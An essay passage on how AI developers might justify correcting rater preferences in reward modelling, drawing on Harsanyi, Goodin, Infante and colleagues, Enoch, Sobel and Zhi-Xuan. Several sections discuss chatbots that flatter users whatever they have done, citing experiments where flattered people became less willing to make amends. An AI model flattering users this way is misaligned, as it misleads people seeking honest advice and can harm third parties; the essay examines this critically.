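Many philosophers who think preferences matter morally would still filter them. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their choices from their true preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable state of mind. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel lists him with Sidgwick, Rawls and others who tie what is good for a person to what she would want if better informed.

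Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism or envy, however well informed they are. He thought utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards a sadist doesn't require helping him hurt someone else.

Robert Goodin, a political theorist, called this sort of filtering "laundering" in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He argued that it can be a way of respecting people. For example, a smoker may wish that she didn't want cigarettes, and someone who ignores her craving respects that wish. Goodin also thought people often launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public.

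A developer can use these arguments for different purposes. If she removed votes for toxic content, she would be applying Harsanyi's ban on antisocial preferences, and she wouldn't have to pretend that the voters were confused. To remove a taste for flattery, she has to claim that raters would lose it if they were better informed, or that they already wish they didn't have it. She could test that claim by asking them.

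### The inner rational agent

Economists who study irrational choices often try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if psychological quirks hadn't interfered. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach usually assumes too much.

In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said how much they would sell it for. Both groups had the same options, since every student would leave with either a mug or money. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

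An economist needs to know the student's true preference before calling one figure a mistake. Infante and colleagues think the usual method models a person as a perfectly rational agent that knows what it wants, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes all the errors. They object that nobody has explained in psychological terms how this agent would reason, or shown that it would have a preference between any two options.

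They illustrate this with Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better for him, he could, like Joe, take whichever is displayed more prominently, without any error in reasoning.

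Style controls run into a similar problem, because every answer has some length and some tone. A rater might prefer the honest answer when both are brief and blunt, but the comforting one when both are long and warm. There may be no further fact about which is her real preference. The Bradley–Terry formula still gives the two answers a definite difference in score, even if she never formed a view that would justify it.

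Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, people who buy exactly the same energy on a more expensive tariff presumably wanted to pay less. Factual errors in preference data are similar, such as when a rater chooses a confident answer that gives the wrong dose. But the daughter's question involves no similarly obvious goal that would show a rater's choice to be a mistake.

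The criticism of preference purification may have a narrower target than it suggests. *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach being criticised. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner rational agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how she reasons. This avoids the dubious psychology, but coherence alone can't tell a developer which preferences to keep. A rater whose verdict changes with the tone can become consistent by always preferring honesty or by always preferring comfort.

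### Enoch's challenge and Sobel's reply

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why anyone who thinks preferences create value would correct them at all. Sobel explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. We change a watch's battery so that the watch will show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, its reading would always be correct, and a new battery couldn't make it more accurate.

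This leaves developers with a dilemma. If an answer is better because raters prefer it, the 73% who chose the long answer made it the better one, and a correction can only make the result wrong. If a correction makes the signal more accurate, there must be a standard of accuracy independent of the raters' preferences. Those preferences are then evidence about that standard, and the developer again has to show that the raters' moral judgements are reliable.

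She might reply that corrected preferences give more sensible results. Enoch doesn't think this is enough, because many theories could be made to fit the verdicts we already accept. A theory also needs a reason for the correction. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly revise our ordinary idea of value. He thinks the ordinary idea assumes that values are independent of us.

Sobel offers another reason. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best might clean her palate between tastes and change the order of the flavours. These steps make sure that she is responding to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used earlier. She can take them without assuming that any flavour is objectively the best. Similarly, a woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Her desire is for the marriage as she imagines it. Sobel writes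 that informed desires are "more genuinely for their object".

His answer escapes Enoch's dilemma because the correction aims at independent facts about what an option is like, not about how good it is. The shopper who regretted her television had wanted one with an 8K screen, so her feedback in hindsight came closer to what she wanted. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair". If they wanted objective advice, they didn't get what they thought they were choosing, and there is a reason to correct for flattery that doesn't depend on the developer's values.

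The same reason gives less support to a penalty on length. Raters can see how long an answer is. Length may mislead them about how thorough it is, but a rater who simply likes long answers isn't misinformed. Sobel's argument also applies most directly to informing raters and asking them again. A reward head that removes the effect of flattery from the scores doesn't inform raters. At best it predicts what they would choose if they were better informed, and a developer would have to inform some raters to test that prediction.

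Sobel acknowledges that full information may be impossible. He once objected to theories that require it by arguing that nobody can compare all her possible first kisses, because having one changes what the next would be like. Similarly, a rater who has never cared for a parent can't learn everything about the daughter's afternoons by reading about them.

His defence is also about what is good for the person with the desire, though he thinks it extends to reasons for action. A rater's informed wish for praise may show that praise would be good for the rater, but not that it would be good for the daughter. It shows even less about what the daughter owes her father.

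### Role-specific norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference doesn't by itself explain why anyone should act on it. Raters also usually judge how good something is of its kind, such as how well an answer follows instructions, rather than how good it is for the user's life as a whole. A reward model trained on such judgements may not generalise to other situations.

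They propose aligning AI systems with norms for particular tasks and roles, including an ideal of what a good assistant does. We already judge people by such norms. A good doctor doesn't prescribe an antibiotic for a cold just to please the patient, and a good adviser to carers wouldn't tell the daughter that nothing said out of love can be wrong. On this view, a developer would ask raters which answer a good adviser would give, and penalise flattery because it is bad advice.

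This makes the reason for the correction clearer, but it doesn't give the raters authority. Their judgements become evidence about the norms of a role, or applications of norms that somebody else chose. People also disagree about the norms. Some would say a good adviser comforts an exhausted carer first, and others that the adviser owes her a straight answer. A representative vote could help settle what the role should be, but Coyne's conditions would apply to that vote too.

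### A rater who still wants the flattering answer

Suppose the rater who picked the six-paragraph answer learns that the model would have praised the daughter whatever she had done. The rater reads about the experiments in which flattered people became less willing to make amends, and has a week to think. She still prefers the long answer. She explains that carers hear very little praise, and that she would rather have it from a machine than not at all.

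Sobel's reason for correcting the rater no longer applies, because she knows she is choosing flattery. Her choice also passes Harsanyi's test of true preferences, and she doesn't wish to be rid of her preference, as Goodin described. A developer who insists that she doesn't really want praise would have to appeal to something like the inner rational agent. A subjectivist should accept that flattery may be good for her in her own conversations.

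The way she formed her preference might still be a reason to distrust it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences can adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings without becoming better informed. If she came to want automatic praise after a year with a flattering chatbot, giving her more facts may not change her mind. A developer would need to decide which ways of changing people's values are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that there is no obvious way to do this.

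The results also affect people outside the conversation, such as the father, who has an interest in what his daughter reads. The rater isn't malicious, so Harsanyi's ban on antisocial preferences doesn't clearly apply to her. But a developer can still refuse to let a model excuse every lie told out of love, on the grounds that excusing them all may harm people like the father. The developer can make that argument without claiming that the rater was biased.

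The rater could turn on praise as a personal setting, at least for conversations that affect nobody else. The whole representative group decides what the model tells everyone, and she has one vote in it. The others may outvote her, but if raters' preferences are treated as authority, a developer can't discard her vote because she likes flattery. Most of the group, equally well informed, might agree with her and stay within the limits announced beforehand. If the developer still applies the penalty, the developer has withdrawn the consent that the group's authority depended on, and the model now follows the developer's judgement.
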